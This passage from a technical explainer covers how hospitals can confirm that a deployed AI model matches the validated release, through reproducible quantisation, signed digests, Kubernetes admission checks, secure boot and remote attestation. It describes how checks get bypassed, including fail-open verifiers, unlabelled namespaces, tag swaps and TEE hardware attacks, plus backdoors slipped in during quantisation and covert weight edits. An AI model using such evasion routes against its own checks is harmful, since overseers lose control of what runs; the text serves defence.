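| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *W* | The original weights, usually with 16 bits each |
| *θ* | The recipe, which sets the format of each *tensor* (table of weights) |
| *C* | Calibration data: statistics from running the model on sample text, which show which weights matter most |
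| *M* | Other contents of the file, such as the tokenizer and prompt template |
| *E* | The environment: the version of the conversion program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor |

If any input is unknown, an outsider may get a different *Q* and have no way to tell whether the publisher cheated.

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, two of which had no weight file. For 148 of the remaining 198, the original weights and any calibration data were available, at least in principle. But none of the 198 recorded enough about the environment to meet Liu and Tsai's standard for an exact rebuild. The GGUF format has no field for this information. The publishers could have put it in the model's description, but only 19 descriptions named the version of llama.cpp, and none gave the compiler, the processor type or the relevant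 compiler setting.

The score of 0 out of 198 therefore measures record-keeping. Someone who guessed the missing settings correctly could still rebuild some of the files. Liu and Tsai tried this with the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four models, eight files in all, from one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the publisher's descriptions, they could rebuild one 8-bit file and none of the 4-bit ones.

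Two undisclosed settings explained most of the failures. One was the recipe, which kept some tensors at higher precision even though the publisher had labelled the files with a standard format name. Liu and Tsai could read from the finished file which tensors these were.

The other was a compiler setting called *floating-point contraction*, which controls how the processor calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. The processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or round only once, at the end. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. Rounding twice turns 1.0201 into 1.02 and gives 0, while rounding once gives 0.0001.

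To convert the weights to the 4-bit format, the program divides them into small blocks and stores a short whole number for each weight, together with a scale for the block. Multiplying the two gives approximately the original weight. The program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program keeps, and a different scale can change the stored numbers throughout the block.

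With both settings right, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, and five of eight on arm64, the type in phones and newer Apple computers:

| Files | x86 | arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 4-bit | Both exact | Both exact |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 8-bit | Both exact | One tensor differs in each |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 4-bit and 8-bit | Both exact | Both exact |
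| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | Exact | Exact |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | At most 170 of 339 tensors match | 141 of 339 tensors match |

The two near misses on arm64 came from blocks that contained only zeros, which the processors stored as different bytes representing the same numbers. The 7B file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapted itself to the processor it was compiled on, and the researchers never found the right combination. They compared only the weights, because the program also writes the location of the calibration file on the publisher's computer into each finished file.

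Researchers could not recreate the publisher's calibration data, even with the same sample text. Their values typically differed from the publisher's by 0.0055%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the smallest model. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself and record its digest.

The compiler problem is easy to fix by switching off contraction. Liu and Tsai converted a model with 1.5 billion weights into four formats on both types of processor. With the usual settings, the results from the two processors differed for three of the formats, but with contraction off they were identical for all four. The change raised the 4-bit model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750. This increase of about 0.06% is too small to distinguish from chance, although they measured it for only one model and one format. In September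 2026, a proposal to switch contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still waiting for approval.

### Linking the original to the converted file

Suppose the supplier signs *W*, and another company converts it to *Q* and signs that. Both signatures are valid, but neither shows that *Q* came from *W*. The company could have added a backdoor during the conversion.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever does the conversion should sign a manifest containing the digest of *W*, the recipe, the calibration data, the other contents and the environment. Independent rebuilders could then repeat the conversion and publish whether they got the same *Q*, so the hospital would not have to repeat it itself.

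Repeating only a random part of the conversion would save work but could easily miss a small change. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker altered 100 of them, a rebuilder would have to check about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding one. If the attacker altered a single block, the rebuilder would have to check 95% of the file for the same chance.

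An exact rebuild shows only that *Q* was produced from *W* by the stated conversion. It would also reproduce a backdoor already in *W*, including one designed to appear only after quantisation. The laboratory's results for *W* do not automatically apply to *Q*, so it still has to test the version that the hospital will run.

### When the bytes differ

If an exact rebuild fails, the laboratory can measure the differences. In Liu and Tsai's 1.5-billion-weight model, changing the contraction setting altered 0.22% of the 4-bit weights, mostly by tiny amounts. When they tampered with randomly chosen weights, each change was typically about 20 times larger. A test that looks for large changes can therefore detect random tampering, but it has to allow for every environment the publisher might have used. With the environments they tried, about two million altered weights could go unnoticed.

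An attacker who chose the weights carefully needed to change far fewer of them. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the weights for a single token, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests detected the changes, so they recommend relying on exact rebuilds.

The other option is to compare what the original and the rebuilt software do. MHub.ai, a free collection of medical imaging models, does this because its container images change regularly. *MHub.ai* (Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 models, each packaged on top of a shared base image that the build fetches by the tag "latest". Rebuilding a model's image can therefore bring in new libraries even if nobody has changed the model.

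Each model comes with a sample scan and the model's original output for it. Before publishing a rebuilt image, MHub.ai runs the model on the sample again and compares the new output with the original. For models that return numbers or labels, the report lists every value that has changed. For models that outline organs or tumours, the test uses the *Dice score*, which is twice the overlap between the two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. A score of 1 means the outlines are identical, and the test reports anything below 0.99.

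That threshold allows for harmless rounding differences, but it can also hide a serious one. Suppose a model originally marked one tumour of 20,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and another of 200. If the rebuilt version missed the small tumour completely, the Dice score would be

2 × 20,000 / (20,200 + 20,000) ≈ 0.995,

and the test would not report it.

Nürnberg and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may not represent the full variety of patients. The samples are also public, so an attacker could write software that recognises them and behaves normally during the test. The test would miss a program that secretly copied patients' scans.

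The hospital's laboratory could do better by keeping its test images secret and rerunning all of them. If the rebuilt software made the same decision as the validated software on all 3,000 X-rays, the laboratory could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of decisions had changed for similar X-rays. For a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, that allows up to about 100 changed decisions a year. The estimate also assumes that nobody designed the change to avoid the test.

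The hospital can avoid most of this by storing the original container image and reinstalling it. It will still need a rebuilt image when a library inside the original needs a security fix. The rebuilt image will have a new digest, so the laboratory would have to sign a new statement saying which tests it repeated and how much difference it accepted.

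## How is a match enforced from the registry to the running process?

A digest comparison protects patients only if something stops the software when the digests differ. One check at installation is not enough, because files, settings and even the contents of memory can change afterwards. Suppose version 4 of the triage software has passed its tests, and the laboratory has signed a statement containing the digest of the release manifest. The hospital could then enforce the match at each step:

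| Step | Comparison | Who or what makes it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Release manifest with the laboratory's statement | Quality department | The release stays off the approved list |
| Retrieval | Downloaded bytes with the requested digest | Hospital's server | The server discards the download |
| Signature check | Laboratory's signature with its public key | Verification program | The program refuses the release |
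| Admission | Digests in the start request with the approved list | Program that manages the servers | The new software does not start |
| Start-up | Operating system with trusted keys and digests | Server's built-in firmware, then the operating system | The server stops or cannot read the altered file |
| Loading | Weights in memory with the manifest | Serving program | The program exits before it reads an X-ray |
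| Operation | Running versions with the current approved list | Scheduled script | Staff get an alert |
| Update or rollback | The replacement release with the approved list | All of the above again | The current release keeps running |

The approval record should identify the release by its digest, list the machines that will receive it and name the person who approved it. If staff roll back to an earlier version, they need to restore its container, weights and settings together, and that version must still be on the approved list.

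### An admission check

Suppose the hospital runs the software on a group of four servers, called a *cluster*, using Kubernetes, a program that starts containers and restarts them after a crash. Kubernetes starts containers in units called *Pods* and divides the cluster into named areas called *namespaces*. Every request to create a Pod goes to a central program, the API server, which can apply an *admission check* that blocks the request if the software's digest or signature is not approved.

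Real policies use a formal language. In plain words, the hospital's might read:

```
Applies to:            every new or changed Pod in "radiology"
Containers:            only digests on the approved list
Model weights:         only digests on the approved list
Signatures:            the test laboratory must have signed both
If a rule is broken:   deny the request
If the check fails
to run:                deny the request
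```

The API server can compare the digests itself, but it needs an add-on to check signatures. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a working policy that accepts model weights only if they are referenced by digest, come from one internal registry and carry the operator's signature. The model must also have a signed list of its components that declares a permitted licence. The cluster refused one correctly signed model because its licence was not permitted. A hospital could use the same mechanism to require a current validation statement from the laboratory.

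Mikhalev tests the policy every day with seven Pods, one that should start and six that each break a rule. This is worth copying because it would expose a checker that approves everything, like the faulty script for Texas voting machines.

### How unapproved software gets through

An admission policy can be in place without blocking anything. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes three responses to a broken rule. "Deny" blocks the request, "Warn" displays a message, and "Audit" writes to a log. Administrators often begin with warnings so that a new rule doesn't block legitimate software, and they may forget to switch to "Deny". A policy also has no effect until someone creates a separate *binding*, which specifies where it applies.

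Exemptions are another common gap. By default, Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* add-on checks signatures only in namespaces that administrators have labelled for checking, so it won't check triage software that a technician starts in an unlabelled "test" namespace. A rule can also omit the short-lived containers that prepare files before the main program starts, or those that engineers attach to fix a fault.

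If the policy keeps its list of approved digests in a separate object and someone deletes that object, the *parameterNotFoundAction* setting controls what happens. With "Allow", Kubernetes treats the missing list as a passed check, which repeats the Texas error almost exactly.

The verification program can also crash or lose its connection. Kubernetes rejects the request by default if a policy cannot run, but administrators can choose to ignore the error. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* describes a "fail open" event, in which Google's checker, Binary Authorization, is unavailable or too slow and the image starts anyway. An attacker who can disconnect such a checker can start an unapproved image without forging a signature. Staff should later check every image that started this way.

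Kubernetes (2026) describes two further weaknesses. When a cluster starts or recovers from a failure, the API server may accept requests before anyone has restored the policies. Administrators with enough access can also delete a policy, and ordinary policies cannot prevent this. An experimental feature in version 1.36 loads policies from files on disk before the API server accepts any request, and these policies can block the deletion of others. The file-based policies cannot refer to a separate list, so the hospital would have to write the approved digests into the policy file. Each API server also reads its own copy of the files, so one server could still have an old policy.

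None of this stops an administrator with full access to a server from starting a container directly, without asking Kubernetes.

### Between the check and the use

Programmers call the interval between checking something and using it the *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. Suppose a request names an image by the tag "v4". The verification program looks up the tag, finds the approved image and allows the request. The server then looks up the same tag to download the image. If an attacker has pointed the tag at a different image in between, the server downloads an image that the program never checked.

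The solution is to start the container from the verified digest. SUSE's *Signature verifier policies* describes functions that return the digest of the image they verified, but the policy's author must make sure the container uses that digest. Sigstore's add-on itself replaces the tag with the digest.

Weights often create a longer gap because programs may download them at start-up, after the admission check has approved the container. The hospital can prevent this by storing the weights in its own registry and blocking the container's internet access. Blocking every route takes care. Until an update in October 2026, Mikhalev's supposedly isolated cluster could still send data out through the system that looks up internet addresses.

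Kubernetes can now attach weights from a registry to a Pod as a read-only folder, which lets the admission check cover them. But the example in Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* names the files by tag. Its setting "IfNotPresent" makes each server keep any copy it already has. If the supplier moves the tag, a server with the old copy will keep using it, while a newly added server will download the new one. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* explains that with the setting "Always", restarting the Pod fetches whatever the tag now points to. A restart after a power cut could therefore change the model. Naming the weights by digest avoids both problems.

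Admission checks also do not react to later decisions, so if the laboratory withdraws version 4, Pods already running it will continue. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* describes a service that reviews running Pods at least once every 24 hours and logs violations, but does not stop the Pods. The service examines which images the Pods use, so it would not detect that someone had altered a file on the server after the download.

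### Start-up and loading

An intruder who controls the operating system can interfere with any check that runs on it, so *secure boot* starts checking before the operating system loads. The server's firmware contains a set of trusted public keys and uses them to check the signature on the first program it starts. That program then checks the core of the operating system. If either check fails, the server stops booting.

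Secure boot is vulnerable to rollback attacks. In 2023 the security company ESET described BlackLotus, malware that got around secure boot by installing an old Microsoft start-up program that many computers still trusted. The hospital has to install updates that block such programs.

Once the core of the operating system is running, it can check every file it reads. The Linux feature dm-verity divides a read-only disk image into blocks, usually of 4 KB, and hashes each one. It packs these digests into new blocks, 128 to a block, then hashes those blocks and repeats until one *root digest* remains. For 140 GB of weights, this takes four levels and about 1.1 GB of extra storage.

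When a program reads a block, Linux hashes it and checks the result against the digests above it in the hash tree, up to the root. If someone has changed the block, the read fails. The check happens as the data comes off the disk, so there is much less time between checking and use than with a nightly check. The root digest must be stored where an intruder cannot change it, such as in the signed start-up files. It differs from the digests in the laboratory's manifest, so staff should compute it on a trusted computer immediately after checking the files against that manifest.

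The serving program can add its own check by hashing the weights as it loads them. It should read each file into memory once, hash that copy and give the same copy to the model. If it hashes the file and then reads it again, someone could replace the file between the two reads. Some programs save time by *memory mapping*, where the operating system fetches parts of the file only when the model needs them. The model may then use data read from disk long after the hash check, unless dm-verity or a similar feature checks each read.

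Some serving programs also quantise weights while loading them. The file on disk then matches the validated one, but the weights in GPU memory don't. The quantisation setting therefore has to be part of the validated release.

### Changes in memory

Weights can change even after they are loaded correctly. Memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, and a hardware fault or stray radiation can turn a 0 into a 1. Attackers can also cause such errors.

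Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed this on an NVIDIA A6000, a GPU for workstations and servers. They changed one bit in the weights of five image models and measured how often each model's first answer was correct:

| Model | Before | After one bit changed |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
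| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The models choose among 1,000 categories, so these results are no better than guessing. They are the worst of 50 attempts per model. Accuracy fell so far because the changed bit was the most significant bit of the weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format these models used, changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. Changes to two less significant bits lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

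The file on disk does not change, so hashing it again would not reveal the problem. The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction switched off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single error, and it slowed AI programs on this GPU by 3% to 10%.

Error correction alone is no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused errors on an A6000 GPU that error correction could not repair. These occurred about once an hour on average, and each made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. *GPUThor* also showed that an attacker could gain control of the system with error correction on. The hospital should still switch error correction on, but should also keep other people's programs off the GPU.

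The hospital could periodically hash the weights in GPU memory and compare the result with the digest recorded just after loading. It could also run the model on a few X-rays with known results every hour. These test X-rays would quickly expose a collapse like those in the table, but could miss an error that affects only unusual images.

### Installation qualification and the inventory

Medicine factories use a formal procedure called *installation qualification* to show that equipment is what the company intended to install. Staff check each item against its specification and against criteria written beforehand. Tests of whether it works properly usually come afterwards. Under the European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), staff must record any failed result as a deviation and investigate it. They may start the next stage with the deviation unresolved only if a documented assessment shows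 that it won't significantly affect that stage.

Suppose a factory has 12 packaging lines, each with a computer that uses an AI model to reject chipped tablets. For every computer, the qualification record could contain:

- its serial number and location
- the expected digest of the release, copied from the approval record
- the digest that staff measured on the machine, and how they measured it
- the GPU type, driver version and settings
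- the names of the person who did the check and the person who reviewed it

Staff should enter the expected digest first. Otherwise, the reference could come from the installation itself, as the "golden" hashes in Texas did.

Suppose line 7 is switched off during an update. A script that collects digests from every computer that responds will report 11 matches out of 11. A week later, line 7 restarts with the old model. To catch this, the script needs an *inventory*, a list of all the machines that should have the software, and must count a missing response as a failure. This check would also have caught the one server that Knight Capital's technician missed. The inventory should include spare computers, since they may be stored for a year before someone connects one in a hurry.

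The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which covers computerised systems in medicine factories, requires an up-to-date inventory of relevant systems. A draft revision left this requirement out. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering association, objected that companies would then have no clear way to confirm they had validated every system. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead*, the drafters received about 2,900 comments on the revision and expected to finish reviewing them in summer 2026.

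The PIC/S *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), from an international group of medicine inspectorates, leave computer validation to Annex 11. But they call the inventory of equipment and systems a key part of a factory's overall validation plan.

An inventory is more useful if staff can also search it by component. Bisi (2026), in *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?*, recommends storing each release's component list both with the artefact and in a searchable database. If someone finds a flaw in an image-processing library, the factory can then look up which machines use that library.

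### Refusing to run or carrying on

Refusing an update usually does little harm, because the previous version can keep running. Kubernetes can start the new Pods before it stops the old ones. The decision is harder when a server restarts after a power cut and the check fails, because no version is running.

For the X-ray software, a short interruption is probably the smaller risk, because a wrong version can run for much longer than a stoppage lasts. During a stoppage, radiologists still read every image, but in order of arrival. As an example with invented proportions, suppose that one in a hundred X-rays shows a collapsed lung and that the wrong version misses an extra 10% of those. At a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, about 46 would arrive during a four-hour stoppage, so two such stoppages would affect about one patient with a collapsed lung. If the wrong version ran unnoticed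 for a month, it would process about 8,300 X-rays, including 83 with a collapsed lung, and about eight of those patients would lose their place near the front of the queue.

A pump that is giving a patient a sedative should not simply stop if a routine check finds a mismatch. It could sound an alarm and keep running while staff prepare a replacement, then refuse to start the next treatment. The manufacturer has to decide and test this behaviour before approval, because nobody can safely work it out at the bedside.

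The right response also depends on why the check failed. If the digest differs from every approved one, nobody knows what the software will do. If the verification program is offline, the server could, for perhaps 72 hours, accept digests it has checked before. That is safer than accepting any image, although the server might accept one whose approval was recently withdrawn.

Under Annex 11, factories should prepare and test a manual or alternative system for critical processes, and the time it takes to bring into use should reflect the risk. The hospital could store the previous validated release on every server and, twice a year, practise working without the triage queue.

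### Emergency overrides

Some systems let staff bypass a failed check in an emergency, which Google calls "breakglass". Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that when a technician adds a label to the Pod, Binary Authorization lets it start, and the audit log records the event even if the image would have passed the check. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (Cloud Run)* describes an override that includes a written justification. Google's security tools also report overrides as possible attacks, according to Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion*.

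A label is easy to add, so the hospital should restrict who may use it. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. The technician on duty finds out which check failed, saves the logs and a copy of the rejected files, and tries the previous validated release.
2. If that also fails, staff switch to the manual procedure.
3. If the manual procedure would put patients at greater risk, the senior clinician and a second technician can approve an override for one digest and a fixed period, such as 12 hours.
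4. The software displays a notice that it is running without full verification.
5. The quality department finds the cause and reviews the results from that period.

An override makes most sense for a known release with an administrative problem, such as a validation statement that expired the day before. The manual procedure is nearly always safer for files that match no approved digest.

The record should state who requested and approved the override, when it began and ended, which check failed, which digest ran on which machines and why staff could not wait. It should also list the patients whose X-rays the software processed, so that radiologists can review them. The hospital should keep this record on a separate system, where the technician who used the override cannot edit it.

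An override can outlast the emergency because a Pod started under it keeps running until someone stops it. If administrators have set up a matching policy, Google's continuous validation can keep logging the Pod as a violation until the Pod stops. The hospital could also have a script replace the Pod with a validated release when the 12 hours are up, or alert the senior clinician if no validated release is available.

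## How can a machine prove remotely what it is running?

Suppose the supplier stops delivering files and runs the X-ray software on its own servers. The hospital sends each image over the internet and gets a result back. It cannot read the server's disk, and it cannot rely on a digest that the server reports about itself. *Remote attestation* is a statement of what software a distant machine has loaded, signed by a chip. The server's operator should not be able to use the chip's key to sign false statements.

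### Measuring and signing

The chip holds a private key that software cannot read. Its manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Many ordinary computers have a separate security chip for this, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Newer server processors have the function built in.

The chip also has *registers*, small stores that software cannot set directly. A register contains only zeros when the computer starts. Before each new program runs, the program already in control hashes it and sends the digest, called a *measurement*, to the chip. The chip then computes

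new = H(old || measurement),

where H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. If the firmware measures the start-up program (*m*₁), which measures the operating system (*m*₂), which measures the serving program (*m*₃), the register ends up with

H(H(H(0 || *m*₁) || *m*₂) || *m*₃).

The register's value depends on every measurement and on their order. A malicious program cannot keep its own measurement out of that value, because the chip received the measurement before the program ran. The program can add measurements, but it cannot undo one or set the register to a chosen value without breaking the hash function. Only a restart clears the register, and then the measuring begins again. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so the hospital has to trust it.

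Secure boot stops a program with a bad signature, whereas measurement records whatever starts and leaves the decision to someone else. To make that decision, the hospital would go through these steps:

1. It sends the server a fresh random number, called a *challenge*.
2. The chip signs the register values together with that number.
3. The hospital checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate.
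4. It checks that the random number is the one it sent. Otherwise the server could reuse a report from before someone changed the software.
5. It compares the register values with its reference values.

*RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation, separates the last three steps from the hospital's decision. A *verifier* examines the evidence, and a *relying party* uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine. In one of the RFC's examples, a healthcare system sends patient records only to machines known to be in a good state. The test laboratory could act as verifier for many hospitals.

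### Protecting software after it loads

A measurement describes a program at the moment it loads. On an ordinary server, an administrator could later alter the program in memory without changing the register. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. The main types in cloud servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host system never receives.

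NVIDIA's recent GPUs extend this protection to the chip that runs the model. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the connection between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs if the model needs several. The customer checks two reports, one from Intel's processor about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA's GPU about itself. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of the encrypted connection at under 7% for a language model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

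The hospital also has to be sure that its X-rays go to the machine that produced the report. Usually, software in the TEE makes a new key pair and includes the public key in the signed report, so that only this software can decrypt what the hospital sends. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes tests, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, of seven ways to tie a report to an encrypted connection. With all seven, an attacker could still relay a genuine server's report while the customer sent data to a compromised machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, the researchers' summary, reports that the internet standards body has acknowledged the related attacks they found on a draft standard and on an Intel protocol.

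### What the measurement covers

The signed report usually covers the *launch image*, which contains the operating system and the programs that start with it. The server generally loads a model's weights later because they are so large. Unless the designers add a further step, the report will be the same whether the server loads the validated weights or an older version.

| Part of the system | Covered by the launch measurement? | How to cover it |
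|---|---|---|
| Operating system and serving program | Yes, if they are in the image | Compare with the reference value |
| Weights | Usually not | A measured program hashes them while loading and adds the digest to the report |
| System prompt and thresholds | Only if they are in the image | As for weights |
| Settings that the host passes in at start-up | Often not | Measure them, or reject any that could affect the results |
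| Code downloaded later | No | Block it, or measure it before it runs |
| GPU | No | Check the GPU's own report |

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes one design in which a module in the protected operating system measures the AI application itself, and a separate service releases decryption keys only if the measurement is on an approved list. If the supplier encrypted the stored weights, an unapproved program could not read them.

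It is easy to leave gaps in what attestation covers. WhatsApp offers AI summaries of private messages and runs the model in TEEs so that its owner, Meta, cannot read the messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit before launch by the security company Trail of Bits, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. The system loaded some environment variables after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used one to run malicious code while the attestation still appeared valid. The attestation reports also contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely. In addition, the software accepted the version reported by the processor firmware, which compromised firmware could falsify.

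Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, including these three, and partially fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits expects other companies' systems to have similar flaws and recommends testing what happens when a component misbehaves.

### Connecting an audit with later answers

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs to link a model's test results to the answers it gives afterwards. The supplier does not have to show anyone the weights, and the auditor does not have to show the supplier the test questions. The design has three stages:

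1. **Preparation.** A TEE starts from a published image, makes a key pair and puts the public key in an attestation report. The supplier checks the report and sends its model in encrypted form. Software in the TEE quantises the model, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that links the two digests. A supplier that does not need a smaller model can skip this stage.
2. **Audit.** Another TEE receives the encrypted model from the supplier and the encrypted test program and questions from the auditor. It runs the tests in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where neither party's code can interfere with the measurements. It then publishes the overall result in a public log, in a signed statement with the digests of the model, the test program and the questions.
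3. **Answers.** A third TEE fetches these statements from the log. When the supplier loads a model, the TEE hashes it and stops if the digest is not the audited one. Each user receives the answer along with a signed statement that covers the model's digest, the question, the answer and the audit result.

If a supplier gave the auditor a specially tuned model, as Meta did with LMArena, the audit result would be attached to the tuned model's digest, and the third stage would reject any other model. The first stage also links the original weights to the quantised ones, as Liu and Tsai wanted, without anyone having to repeat the conversion. But the design lets a supplier audit the quantised model and then serve the original, on the grounds that one approximates the other. A medical laboratory should not accept this, because quantisation can change the result for borderline cases.

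The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in AWS Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE in Amazon's cloud that did not include a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues asked it 500 questions from each of three standard tests and compared it with the same 4-bit model outside the enclave and with a 16-bit version on a GPU:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
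|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU, according to the paper's table. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token draft X-ray report would take nearly three minutes, compared with a second and a half on the GPU.

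The enclave itself probably did not reduce the accuracy. The 1.2-percentage-point difference between the first two columns could easily be due to chance with 500 questions, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the GPU version's higher precision and longer context. Most of the cost came from the lack of a GPU, so confidential GPUs should make the method much cheaper. The researchers left out details that a real system would need, such as protection against replayed reports.

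### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024. iPhones and other Apple devices send AI requests that are too demanding to process themselves to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a group of servers designed so that even Apple's staff cannot read the requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company records the measurements of all code that runs on these servers in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. A device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and the mechanism that protects their system files from alteration also protects the model files.

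Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of adding a release to the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log for consistency, download the programs for each release and run them in a virtual machine with demonstration models. Apple has published the source code of some important components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. It offers up to $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run code that the attestation does not cover.

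Outsiders cannot examine the servers. Apple says it takes detailed images of the components before sealing each server, and that an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers reach the data centre. The accounting firm Ernst & Young also examined Apple's controls over server setup for the year to April 2026 (Apple, *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls*, 2026).

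In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the attestation of any component that could leak user data now relies on at least two independent hardware vendors, and that another public record lists every Google machine in the system. Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that the two companies built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. In July InfoQ (2026) reported that the service was still a preview and that Apple had not disclosed which Google regions it uses.

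PCC protects privacy, and users' devices accept any release that Apple has approved and logged. A hospital would need a stricter rule. Its software should send X-rays only to servers whose measurements match a release in the laboratory's list, and that list would have to include the weights, the thresholds and the prompt.

### A proposal for hospital equipment

In the slides for a 2026 presentation, *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Brian Trzupek proposes using attestation to check the diagnostic AI model in an MRI machine. Trzupek is an executive at DigiCert, a certificate authority that sells attestation services. A regulator could confirm that the hospital runs the approved version by checking that the model's hash in the attestation matches the hash of the version it cleared.

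For scanners already in hospitals, Trzupek suggests using the TPM, if there is one, and recording reference measurements once while the machine is in a known good state. This has the same weakness as ES&S's "golden" hashes, because the wrong software might already be on the scanner. Using the laboratory's own digest of the model as the reference would avoid this problem for the weights, but Trzupek acknowledges in the slides that no standard format yet exists for reference values of AI weights. Trzupek also recommends checking only at safe moments, such as start-up, so that the software never shuts down with a patient in the scanner.

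One slide refers to "a real deployment" and shows the log of a cloud virtual machine as it starts, obtains a certificate and decrypts a model. The slide does not mention a hospital, scanner or regulator.

### Chip makers, physical attacks and reference values

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. Someone who extracted the chip's key or found a flaw in its design could produce a convincing report about software that was not running. Users of the Nitro prototype had to trust one company, Amazon, to both supply the trusted hardware and operate the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware. Faking a result would then require compromising all of the hardware, but a failure in any one manufacturer's hardware would expose the weights and test questions.

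TEE makers designed their products mainly to resist software attacks. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device attached to the memory bus of current Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on those processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand attackers with physical access, and Intel repeats this position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

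Two more disclosures followed in 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a device that costs less than $200 to build. An attacker who controls a server's software and has brief physical access to the hardware could use it to make an Intel virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported flaws in AMD's system, one of which lets an attacker forge attestation reports.

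These attacks matter most when the supplier owns the servers, because the party the hospital wants to check then has all the physical access it needs. The hospital could require the supplier to use an independent cloud company's data centre, so that a dishonest supplier would need help from someone on the cloud company's staff.

Reference values need continual updating because security updates to the processor's firmware, the operating system or the GPU software can change the measurements even if the X-ray model stays the same. The hospital will reject a correctly updated server if its list lacks the new values, and will accept firmware with known flaws if it keeps old values for too long. The values also come from different organisations, such as the chip maker, the cloud company and the supplier. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a proposed common format for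 them and calls it unrealistic to expect every customer to evaluate the evidence itself.

The laboratory could reduce the work by requiring an exact digest only for the weights, settings and serving program, and a minimum security version for the processor's firmware. It would also need a reproducible launch image, since otherwise it would have to trust the supplier about what a measurement stood for. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on reproducibility but had not fully achieved it.

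### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A supplier could instead prove mathematically which model it used. It first publishes a *commitment*, a value that binds it to a hidden model without revealing it. In the simplest form,

*c* = H(*W* || *r*),

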